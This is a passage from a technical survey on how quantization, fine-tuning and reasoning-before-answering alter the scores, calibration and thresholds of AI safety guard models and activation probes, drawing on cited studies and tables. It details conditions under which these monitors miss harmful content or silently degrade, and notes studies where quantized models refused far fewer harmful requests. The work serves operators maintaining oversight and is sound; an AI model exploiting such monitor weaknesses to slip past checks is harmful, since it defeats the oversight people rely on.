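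Quantization also seems to affect small models more. Khan and T tested Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy had almost the same accuracy as the original (49.5% against 49.6%) but gave a different answer to 5.0% of the questions. A copy at about six bits scored 49.8% and gave a different answer from the 8-bit copy on 15.8%. At about four bits, half the answers differed and accuracy fell to 36.8%. These questions were hard for the model, so many of its answers were near ties. A guard model's answers on ordinary traffic should change less often. Still, operators who want a cheap classifier are likely to pick a small model and then quantize it.

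Compression can also change a model's scores while leaving nearly all of its labels the same. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya by deleting the top seven of its 28 layers rather than by rounding. Only 1.0% of its decisions changed, but its average confidence dropped from 92% to 35%. An operator who compared only labels would have approved a model whose scores no longer fitted any of the old thresholds. Rounding did not change the scores this much in the settings above, but this case shows why a comparison has to include them.

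### Confidence and calibration in general language models

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues reduced models from four families to 4-bit weights in an early study of confidence, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024). They used GPTQ, which rounds weights one layer at a time and uses sample text to keep the errors small. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, LLaMA's average confidence in the true answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%, and Mistral's from 61.1% to 59.7%. BLOOM and OPT lost less. Confidence changed most on items where the original model had been unsure.

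Average confidence in wrong answers stayed at about 95% after quantization, so a high score was no better a sign of a correct answer than before.

Quantization raised calibration error by 4.1 percentage points for LLaMA on HellaSwag but lowered it by 2.9 points for the smallest BLOOM model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that quantization generally makes calibration worse. Their results support this as a tendency, but there are too many exceptions to predict what will happen to a particular model on a particular task.

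In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models including Llama 2, Mistral, Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5. They found that quantization usually changed calibration little and in no consistent direction. At lower precision, Mistral tended to become better calibrated, while the Qwen models stayed the same or became worse.

One of the study's five datasets is close to safety classification because it required models to say whether online comments were toxic. On that task, the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B lost 14% in accuracy and 13% in average confidence. This was an exception, as most accuracy losses in the study were between 1% and 4%. Llama-2-7B is also a general model with no special training as a classifier. But an operator who read only the overall conclusion would not expect a loss of that size on a moderation task.

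Quantization may preserve the ranking of answers by confidence better than the confidence values themselves. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits per weight and at roughly five or six. Cacioli used ROC-AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in each of four subjects. The order of the subjects was the same at both precisions, with arts highest and science lowest. M-ratio, which adjusts for how hard the questions are for the model, put the subjects in a completely different order.

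Cacioli recommends ROC-AUC as the measure that does not depend on the format, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from a single model in two formats. The four subjects kept the same order by ROC-AUC in both formats, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Their values still changed, with quantization lowering ROC-AUC from 0.668 to 0.629 for geography and raising it from 0.680 to 0.710 for arts.

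### Prompt and scoring rule against precision

Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, measured quantization alongside prompt layout and the method of turning token probabilities into a score, two choices that operators rarely think of as modifications. Their models sorted 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five classes, such as "methods" and "results". They compared two scoring methods and two prompts, one with structured delimiters and one with bare text.

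Each label is three to five tokens long, so there is a choice of how to score it. Summed scoring adds the log probabilities of the label's tokens, while mean scoring divides that sum by the number of tokens. Both then convert the five labels' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The table gives ECE for Mistral-7B-Instruct and for BioMistral, a related model with further training on medical papers.

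| Model and prompt | Scoring | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, structured | Summed | 27.0% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, structured | Mean | 4.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct, bare | Summed | 21.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, bare | Mean | 15.7% | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| BioMistral, structured | Summed | 11.7% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| BioMistral, structured | Mean | 25.9% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
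| BioMistral, bare | Summed | 10.4% | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| BioMistral, bare | Mean | 29.6% | 30.2% | 32.9% |

Quantizing these two models from 16 bits to eight or four changed ECE by at most 4.1 percentage points. Changing the scoring rule at the same precision changed it by up to 26.6 points, and changing the prompt changed it by up to 13.7. The scoring rule barely affected accuracy, so an accuracy test would not reveal that the rule had changed.

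The BioMistral rows also show that the same modification can look good or bad depending on the scoring method. Using 4-bit weights lowered the model's ECE under summed scoring but raised it under mean scoring. This would happen if rounding made the model's probabilities less extreme, because the summed scores were too confident and the mean scores were probably already too cautious. Rasmussen and Qin give no margins of error for ECE and don't treat these differences as reliable, but all four comparisons between 16-bit and 4-bit weights fit this explanation.

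They also fitted a temperature, the constant by which temperature scaling divides scores, for each version under summed scoring. A temperature above 1 means the original scores were too extreme. They fitted each temperature on 200 sentences and measured ECE on another 200, so the starting ECE values differ from those above.

| Model and prompt | 16 bits: temperature, ECE before and after | 8 bits: temperature, ECE before and after | 4 bits: temperature, ECE before and after |
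|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, structured | 4.64, 30.7% → 7.3% | 4.01, 29.5% → 8.3% | 4.01, 30.9% → 8.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, bare | 2.59, 26.1% → 6.6% | 2.23, 24.3% → 8.2% | 2.59, 26.6% → 9.8% |
| BioMistral, structured | 1.67, 15.1% → 7.9% | 1.67, 18.8% → 10.5% | 1.44, 9.9% → 8.8% |
| BioMistral, bare | 1.44, 15.3% → 7.2% | 1.44, 14.2% → 6.1% | 1.25, 10.5% → 8.5% |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in every version. The temperatures differed much more between models and prompts than between precisions. Rasmussen and Qin tried 64 candidate temperatures, each about 16% higher than the one before. Each quantized version's temperature was either the same as its 16-bit original's or one step away. With so few sentences, the experiment can't show whether the quantized versions needed new temperatures.

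Most guard models give their verdict in one token, so the choice between summed and mean scoring doesn't affect them. Their scores still depend on the prompt and on the rule for counting different spellings of the label. When an operator installs a quantized guard, the software that runs it often changes too, which may change the prompt format or the scoring rule. In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of those changes can be mistaken for effects of quantization.

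### Quantized guard models already in use

Meta released a 4-bit version of Llama Guard 3-1B, and other developers have published compressed versions of larger guards. But no published test appears to measure a guard model's calibration, or its recall at a fixed false positive rate, before and after quantization.

The most careful comparisons come from the software company Red Hat, which tested a version of Llama Guard 4 with 8-bit weights and activations against the original on a collection of safety datasets. It reports recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags) and F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe). Recall fell from 77.6% to 76.9% on AART, a set of adversarial prompts, and rose from 93.1% to 93.5% on AdvBench Behaviors. A second version, in an 8-bit floating-point format called FP8, had a recall of 77.5% on AART.

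These are good results for the default threshold, but they leave most of the question open. A net loss of 0.7 points could come from seven newly missed attacks in 1,000, or from 30 newly missed and 23 newly caught. On both datasets, the F1 values are exactly what the recall figures give when precision is 100%, as it must be if every prompt is unsafe, so these two comparisons can't show a rise in false alarms. F1 and recall also don't show whether an item's score has dropped from 0.98 to 0.96.

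Volunteers often publish less validation. AMAImedia's *Qwen3 8B Guard Gen NOESIS AWQ INT4*, a 4-bit version of Qwen3Guard, lists a test on a single harmless text, "Hello, world". The model called it safe, then repeated the question until the output ended. This kind of test is meant only to confirm that the file loads and produces text, which it did. tengsnake's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4* offers a 4-bit version of Meta's larger guard.

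Converting a model into another file format can also break its scores for reasons unrelated to rounding. *Llama Guard 1B Model Predictions After Quantization*, a forum post by Baharababah, reports that quantized copies of Llama Guard 3-1B labelled everything "unsafe" with the original tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and everything "safe" with the tokenizer supplied with the copy. This is a single report, and a software mismatch is a more likely cause than rounding. *Prompt Guard*, mondk's model card for a converted version of Meta's jailbreak detector, advises anyone who needs exact confidence scores to run the original model instead.

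Evidence on probes is even scarcer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how strongly harmful content stands out in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The signal fell from 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits to 5.42 at 4 bits, a drop of 4.4%, the largest for any concept tested. This suggests that a probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after the monitored model is quantized. The old threshold might not still work, though, because quantization could shift the activations for both kinds of prompt by the same amount, which would change all the probe's scores but leave the two kinds just as far apart.

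### How far the general results apply to guard models

Guard models are language models, so rounding shifts their logits in the same way and very likely flips some of their labels. A flip is less likely when the two label logits are far apart, so the number of flips depends largely on the usual gap between them. Guards may have fewer flips because training on hard labels rewards large gaps. Khan and Tiwari found that 4-bit rounding in small groups changed 10.6% of Laya's decisions before training on the tasks and 5.5% after it. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) treats accuracy as a fair test of 4-bit quantization for classification, but finds hidden damage in document search, where training does nothing to separate the best document from the second best.

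That contrast is less reassuring for an operator with a strict threshold. If the system may refuse only one harmless message in 1,000, the threshold depends on how the highest-scoring safe messages rank against the unsafe ones. Training on hard labels pushes all safe messages toward a low score but does little to order the difficult ones that still score high. At that threshold, the classifier's task is more like ranking documents than choosing a label, so results on labels probably make quantization look safer than it is.

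Studies of refusals in general models give another reason for caution. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 11 checkpoints with 4-bit weights. In seven of them, output quality looked acceptable but the refusal rate had dropped by roughly 12 to 68 percentage points. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* that Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 2% of its accuracy on medical multiple-choice tests at four bits, but refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests. Losses this large are less likely in a guard model, because it is trained only to give safety verdicts, while refusing is one of many behaviors a general model learns.

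The same clinical study found that 8-bit GPTQ never lowered accuracy by more than 1.9% on those tests, which agrees with the results for Laya and with Red Hat's figures. Rounding a guard's weights to eight bits with a careful method will therefore probably leave nearly all of its labels unchanged. At four bits, a few percent of labels will probably change on familiar traffic, and more on new kinds of attack or in very small guards. An operator can't predict from the number of bits whether calibration will get better or worse. There is no direct evidence on thresholds such as 0.975 at either precision, so an operator who reuses one from the 16-bit model is relying on a false alarm rate that no one has measured for the quantized model.

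## What does fine-tuning do to the scores?

Rounding errors push scores up about as often as down. Fine-tuning moves a classifier's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new examples, so it can shift many scores the same way. It can make a guard model too sure of itself, and it can erase whatever the guard used to tell harmful text from harmless text. (Fine-tuning the monitored model is a different case, since it leaves a guard's weights alone but changes what a probe reads.)

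### Why confidence keeps rising

Guard models usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the correct label's logit pulls further ahead of the other's. If $d$ is that lead and $p$ the probability it gives the correct label, a training step pushes $d$ upward with a strength of

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d}} = 1 - p$$

An example pushes with a strength of 0.45 at $p = 0.55$ and 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. The push weakens but never stops, so confidence keeps rising after the predicted label is correct.

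Cross-entropy can lead to overconfidence when the guard memorises its training examples. Suppose the training data include ten borderline messages that the guard can't tell apart, and six are labelled "unsafe". The average loss is lowest when the guard gives all ten an unsafe probability of 0.6, which is the true frequency. But if the guard has seen the messages often enough to recognise each one, it can lower the loss further by scoring the six unsafe ones near 1 and the other four near 0. It will then tend to give unjustified extreme scores to new borderline messages too.

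Small datasets make this more likely because each example is repeated more often. In 2,000 updates of 32 examples each, a guard trains on every item in a set of 64,000 once, but on every item in a set of 640 a hundred times. A retrained probe has the same problem. If it has more weights than training examples, it can nearly always separate those examples perfectly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, unless the developer penalises large weights.

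In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues tracked accuracy and confidence while they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a general language model, on science questions. When the model could already answer the training questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates but confidence kept rising, ending above 85% on average for both right and wrong answers. When the questions were new to the model, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Calibration was worse when one in five training questions was familiar than when none were. An operator who retrains a guard on past traffic risks the same overconfidence, because the guard already classifies most of that traffic correctly.

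The table gives their results for the same model on five sets of questions. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA setting trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

| Training set | Training examples | Error rate after fine-tuning | ECE after fine-tuning |
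|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (small) | 580 | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| WinoGrande (medium) | 2,258 | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 9.5% |

In most rows ECE is only slightly below the error rate, as happens when a model is almost certain of everything. If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence was at least 96% in every row. So the larger datasets seem to have lowered ECE mainly by making the model more accurate, and hardly at all by making it less confident. The datasets also differ in difficulty, and only the two WinoGrande rows share test questions. In those rows, the larger training set lowered ECE from 20.5% to 14.8%.

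Wang and colleagues then added label smoothing, but only for examples the model already seemed to know, identified by their low loss during training. ECE dropped to between 2.0% and 8.9% on the five sets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Deleting familiar examples instead was less reliable. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

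### Evidence from general language models

GPT-4 is the best-known early case. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for the finding that post-training damages calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the same report for a likely reason, that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on too few answers.

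Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. ECE rose only from 5.7% to 8.0% for the largest Llama model, but from 6.2% to 38.4% for the smallest Gemma model. Putting the question in the chat format that the post-trained models expect raised ECE by another 2.7 points on average.

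How a model is fine-tuned probably matters more than whether it is fine-tuned. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Fine-tuning on example answers uses cross-entropy loss, whose average over fresh data is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The DPO loss lacks this property. The damage is not necessarily permanent. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a further round of fine-tuning designed for calibration substantially repaired models that preference training had made overconfident.

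Developers usually train guards on labelled examples with cross-entropy, so the GPT-4 result is an imperfect guide to what happens when an operator adds a category of harm. The result is more relevant to guards that learn to reason before answering, because developers train some of these on preferences or rewards.

Studies of ordinary fine-tuning give mixed results. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests six models on three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) with twelve measures of confidence. After fine-tuning, confidence was worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. The way the study counts may explain this near-even split. Two of its measures are average token probability, which is high when a model is confident, and entropy, which is high when it is unsure. Their changes are nearly equal and opposite in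 all 18 pairs of model and task, as would happen if the sign of entropy had not been reversed. An improvement in one would then count as a decline in the other.

Token probability is the measure closest to a guard's score. Used alone, it ranked answers better after fine-tuning in 13 of the 18 pairs. Four of the five declines were in mathematics. Token probabilities also tended to rise during training whether or not the answers improved, which would make a fixed threshold unreliable even where the ranking improved.

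LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, is not reliably better for calibration than full fine-tuning. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that RoBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an ECE of 1.8% after full fine-tuning and about 15% after LoRA. The LoRA versions were probably underconfident, since their average confidence was only 76% to 80%, compared with 96% for the fully fine-tuned version. *HypeLoRA* (2026) reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in calibration for the same model on other tasks, and that freezing part of the matrices LoRA adds lowered ECE but somewhat reduced accuracy. With Llama3-8B, LoRA led to strong overconfidence. An operator therefore can't infer from the use of LoRA whether a model's confidence scores will be too high or too low.

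The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects the scores. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures the confidence that models state in words. In one setting, standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of this stated confidence by 14.7 points, while a method that adjusts the learning rate based on the loss raised it by 9.1.

### Guards trained on harmless instructions

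Overconfidence doesn't impair a guard's ability to classify, but fine-tuning can also destroy that ability. A guard separates harmful from harmless text by producing different activations for the two. If the new training data never require that distinction, losing it doesn't increase the training loss, so updates that help with the new task may overwrite it.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety classifiers, Granite Guardian, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used LoRA and 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. Training made three passes through the examples, fewer than 200 updates in total. They then gave each classifier 20 harmful prompts and used two keyword lists to label each output as a refusal, as compliance with the harmful request, or, if it matched neither list, as ambiguous.

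| Guard model | Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | Refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| WildGuard (7B) | Refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |

The last column shows the effect of a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that discourages unwanted changes. Hossain and colleagues first ran 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original guard and extracted 32 directions in its activations, chosen mainly to capture the difference between the two groups. During fine-tuning, they penalised the guard for moving its activations along those directions:

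$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \bigl\lVert \hat{F}_\ell \odot U_\ell^{\top}\bigl(h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^{0}(x)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell^{0}(x)$ and $h_\ell(x)$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ before and during fine-tuning, $U_\ell$ holds the 32 directions, and $\hat{F}_\ell$ gives more weight to directions along which activations are large. The program averages the penalty over the safety prompts. It raises $\lambda$ when the new task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions and lowers it when they pull in the same direction. The guard can still learn because its activations are free to change in directions outside these 32.

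After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of 20 prompts to refusing none, and the regulariser brought it back to 15. That change is too large to be due to chance. The other results are much weaker evidence, since each prompt accounts for five percentage points. Llama Guard 3 went from one refusal to three, so fine-tuning improved it by this measure.

The measure suits these models badly because a guard is meant to output a label, while a reply like "I can't help with that" is what a chatbot would write. The original Llama Guard 3 scored 5% here but correctly flagged about 65% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts in the audit by Liu and colleagues, so most of its "ambiguous" outputs may have been ordinary verdicts. WildGuard's rate of successful attacks, which rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the regulariser, has a similar weakness. Llama Guard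 3 judged WildGuard's output, and the rate doesn't measure how many harmful prompts WildGuard would have labelled "safe".

An operator would also be unlikely to choose this training data. Alpaca is used to train models to follow instructions, while a hospital adapting a guard would normally use medical conversations with safety labels. Training on those labels would continue to teach the guard to tell harmful text from harmless text.

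A numerical failure may also explain Granite Guardian's collapse. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00, down from 12.19, and its similarity to the original model was also 0.00 on two separate measures. Gradual forgetting rarely ends in exact zeros, but a numerical failure that wiped out the activations would produce all three at once. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos report that a slightly later version of Granite Guardian was unstable when they fine-tuned it, so they stored its final layer at higher precision. Hossain and colleagues used low-precision 4-bit weights when they fine-tuned the version that collapsed.

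An operator could end up with the same broken guard whatever the cause, so the experiment is a useful warning that a guard can stop working. Hossain and colleagues did not measure confidence scores, so the experiment is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Checking the label mass

A guard that has stopped writing valid labels can still produce scores. If the operator's software reads the guard's written answer, it will find no valid label and can raise an error. But if the software renormalises the logits of "safe" and "unsafe", as most scoring code does, it will always get a number between 0 and 1.

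Suppose that before fine-tuning, a guard model reads a harmful message and, across its whole vocabulary, assigns a probability of 0.90 to "unsafe" and 0.08 to "safe" as the first word of its reply. The score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.90 / 0.98, or 0.92. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the guard is more likely to begin with a word like "Sure", and the probabilities fall to 0.0009 for "unsafe" and 0.0001 for "safe". The score is now 0.0009 / 0.0010, or 0.90. A system with a threshold of 0.8 blocks the message both times, and nothing in the log looks unusual. But the second score compares two words that the guard is now very unlikely to produce, and the fine-tuning did nothing to keep their ratio meaningful.

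This change is plausible because, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note, chat models tend to open with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure". The probability of their first token is therefore a poor indicator of whether their answer is correct.

The remedy is to record the label mass, which is the share of the full probability that the two labels hold together:

$$m = \frac{e^{\ell_U} + e^{\ell_S}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell_v}}$$

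The sum in the denominator runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the guard accepts several spellings of a label, the numerator has to include all of them. In the example, $m$ falls from 0.98 to 0.001. The guard computes all these logits anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. An operator can measure $m$ on a fixed set of messages before and after fine-tuning, and treat the guard as having given no verdict on any live message where $m$ is unusually low.

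The choice of training loss affects the label mass. Cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary rewards a guard for moving probability from every other token to the correct label. A loss computed only from the two-label score rewards the right ratio between the labels, whatever their total probability. Lek and colleagues addressed a similar problem in LLaDA-Guard, which scores how well each label explains a text. Their main loss compares the two labels, so it could be low even when both explained the text very poorly, as long as the correct one explained it better. They added a second term that rewards the model when the correct label explains the text well.

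A high label mass is necessary but not enough, because a guard that labels every message "safe" with a probability of 0.99 would also pass the check. The check doesn't work for probes or for guards with a separate classification layer, because their outputs cover only the two labels and always add up to 1.

### Training that improved calibration

*Guarding the Meaning* provides the clearest evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always spoil scores. Pinneri and Louizos wanted guards to give the same score to sentences with the same meaning. They had a language model paraphrase responses and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. The guard then scored every version, and LoRA training moved those scores toward a common target without needing human labels.

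The choice of target was critical. If most versions of a response score low for safety and a few score high, the method sets the target at the 25th percentile, which is 0.35 for scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. If a few versions score unusually low, it uses the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it uses the 40th.

The paper reports a cut in ECE of up to 40%, but the largest drop in its results is about 35%, and calibration got worse for two of the six guards. The table shows ECE on BeaverTails and the temperature that best calibrated each guard. A temperature below 1 means the scores were too cautious rather than too extreme. The search for the best temperature stopped at 5.0.

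| Guard model | ECE before → after training | Best temperature before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 28.3% → 18.5% | 5.0 → 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 25.6% → 18.3% | 5.0 → 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 48.3% → 42.3% | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 48.3% → 44.4% | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 4.7% → 8.9% | 1.1 → 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 8.7% → 12.7% | 1.0 → 0.6 |

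The temperatures suggest that the training made scores less extreme in general, which helped guards that were badly overconfident. The Granite Guardian models were well calibrated to begin with, so it left them underconfident. The smaller model's ECE nearly doubled, although Pinneri and Louizos describe the models' calibration as maintained.

Making a guard consistent is not enough to calibrate it. Pulling the scores for each set of paraphrases toward their mean left average ECE over the six guards unchanged at 27.3%, and pulling them toward their median raised it to 28.7%. Only the skew-based target lowered it, to 24.2%. These results count against the paper's claim of a deep connection between consistency and calibration.

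In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained directly for calibration. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and AI agent transcripts, then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on all the versions, with a new classification layer to produce the score. One term in the loss compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If the confidence is 0.95 and the average is 0.70, the gap is 0.25. The loss term subtracts a tolerance of 0.05 and squares the remaining 0.20. The penalty is twice as large for overconfidence as for underconfidence, because a person or a stronger model can review a cautious decision.

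On eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, fine-tuning with the full method changed average ECE by only 0.04 percentage points. The differences appeared on three benchmarks whose formats or safety policies were not in the training data.

| Version of the guard | ECE on ATBench (agent transcripts) | ECE on PolicyGuardBench (agent transcripts with a policy) | ECE on DynaBench (conversations with a policy) |
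|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuned on labels only | 38.6% | 37.8% | 22.1% |
| Full method without the calibration term | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Full method | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

Ordinary training on labels helped somewhat even here, partly because the original guard classified these formats badly. But the calibration term accounted for most of the improvement, with little effect on accuracy. It also made thresholds carry over better to new benchmarks. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold that let the guard decide at least 80% of the development examples itself. On the three new benchmarks, the guard trained without the calibration term decided 34% to 42% of items, while the guard trained with the full method decided 73% to 78%.

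### Which fine-tuning harms scores and which helps

Training a guard on data without any safety classification tasks is the riskiest choice, since it can remove the ability to classify altogether. Mixing labelled safety examples into the new data should reduce that risk, and so should a penalty like the one Hossain and colleagues used, although their evidence for it is limited. Training on labelled examples is less likely to reduce accuracy but will often inflate confidence, especially if the dataset is small, training repeats it many times, and the guard already classifies most of the examples correctly. Preference training is likely to be worse for calibration than full fine-tuning or LoRA with cross-entropy.

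Fine-tuning is most likely to help when the loss includes a direct check on confidence and the data cover the formats the guard will receive. Even then, the result depends on the guard's starting point. Training that softens scores corrects Llama Guard 3 but introduces error in Granite Guardian, so an operator needs to know whether a guard is overconfident before choosing a correction method. Fine-tuning is also supposed to change some decisions, so the old threshold may no longer be right even when calibration improves. For example, if an overconfident guard learns to score its doubtful blocks at 0.7 instead of 0.95, it is better calibrated, but a system that blocks at 0.9 will now let those messages through.

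## What happens when the classifier reasons before it answers?

Having a guard model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict can change its scores, even though its weights stay the same. Many general language models have a setting for this, and developers now train some guards to do it. GuardReasoner, for example, learned from about 127,000 conversations with safety labels and written reasoning. The reasoning gives a person something to check and sometimes makes the verdicts more accurate, but it can make the scores much less useful.

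Chegini and colleagues at Apple measured the effect of this switch in October 2025. They tested five chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), none of which had special safety training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training data. They evaluated the models on four sets of user prompts and five sets of responses, including ToxicChat, BeaverTails and HarmBench.

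In both modes, the team took the score from the logits of the two labels, after an opening that only a label could follow. When the model reasoned first, their software added that opening after the model had written its explanation. Models built to reason do so by default, so for the mode without reasoning, the team inserted an empty reasoning block to prevent it.

| Model | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, direct → reasoning |
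|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5% → 65.8% | 21.7% → 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6% → 78.9% | 33.5% → 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% → 81.9% | 32.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% |
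| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models, though by less than one percentage point in three of them, but it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all nine. At that rate, the fine-tuned classifier lost about two thirds of its recall and caught nothing on two of the response sets, HarmBench and XSTest. Its losses were smaller at looser limits. At a 5% false positive rate, its recall fell from 62.6% to 46.0%.

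At the default threshold of 0.5, the same classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe items after reasoning but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. No threshold produced both a low false-alarm rate and useful recall.

### Why mistakes become certain

To see where the scores went wrong, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, added the opening of the answer, and read the score. For one safe ToxicChat prompt, the unsafe probability from the untuned Llama-3-8B climbed from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its reasoning.

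They then averaged these curves over all the safe inputs that a model ended up labelling "unsafe", and the averages also rose steadily toward certainty. Some rise was inevitable because they picked only inputs whose final score was above 0.5, but that doesn't explain why the scores ended so close to 1.

Reasoning can still reduce the number of false alarms. Untuned Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. With reasoning, it got 705 of those right but wrongly flagged 63 new ones, for a total of 453 false alarms. However, these remaining false alarms have scores as high as those of real attacks.

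Suppose a test has 1,000 safe and 200 unsafe items, and the operator allows ten false alarms. When the guard answers directly, 150 safe items score above 0.5, but only ten score above 0.93. A threshold of 0.93 catches 80 unsafe items, so recall is 40%. When the guard reasons first, only 100 safe items score above 0.5, but 60 of them score above 0.99. The operator has to raise the threshold to 0.9999 to keep false alarms to ten, and only 28 unsafe items score above that, so recall falls to 14%.

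The damage here is to the ranking, so temperature scaling can't undo it.

A likely cause is that the label comes after the conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, argues that a model which reasons first has already committed itself in prose, so the verdict token only copies that commitment. In terms of probability, the chance that a guard calls input $x$ unsafe is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ it might write:

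$$P(U \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(U \mid x, r)$$

Each run produces only one reasoning text, so the software's score is $P(U \mid x, r)$. If seven in ten possible texts would end with the conclusion that a message is harmful, and the label token matches the conclusion with a probability of 0.99, the probability of a harmful label averaged over all possible texts is about 0.70. But any single run gives a score of 0.99 or 0.01.

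### Later evidence

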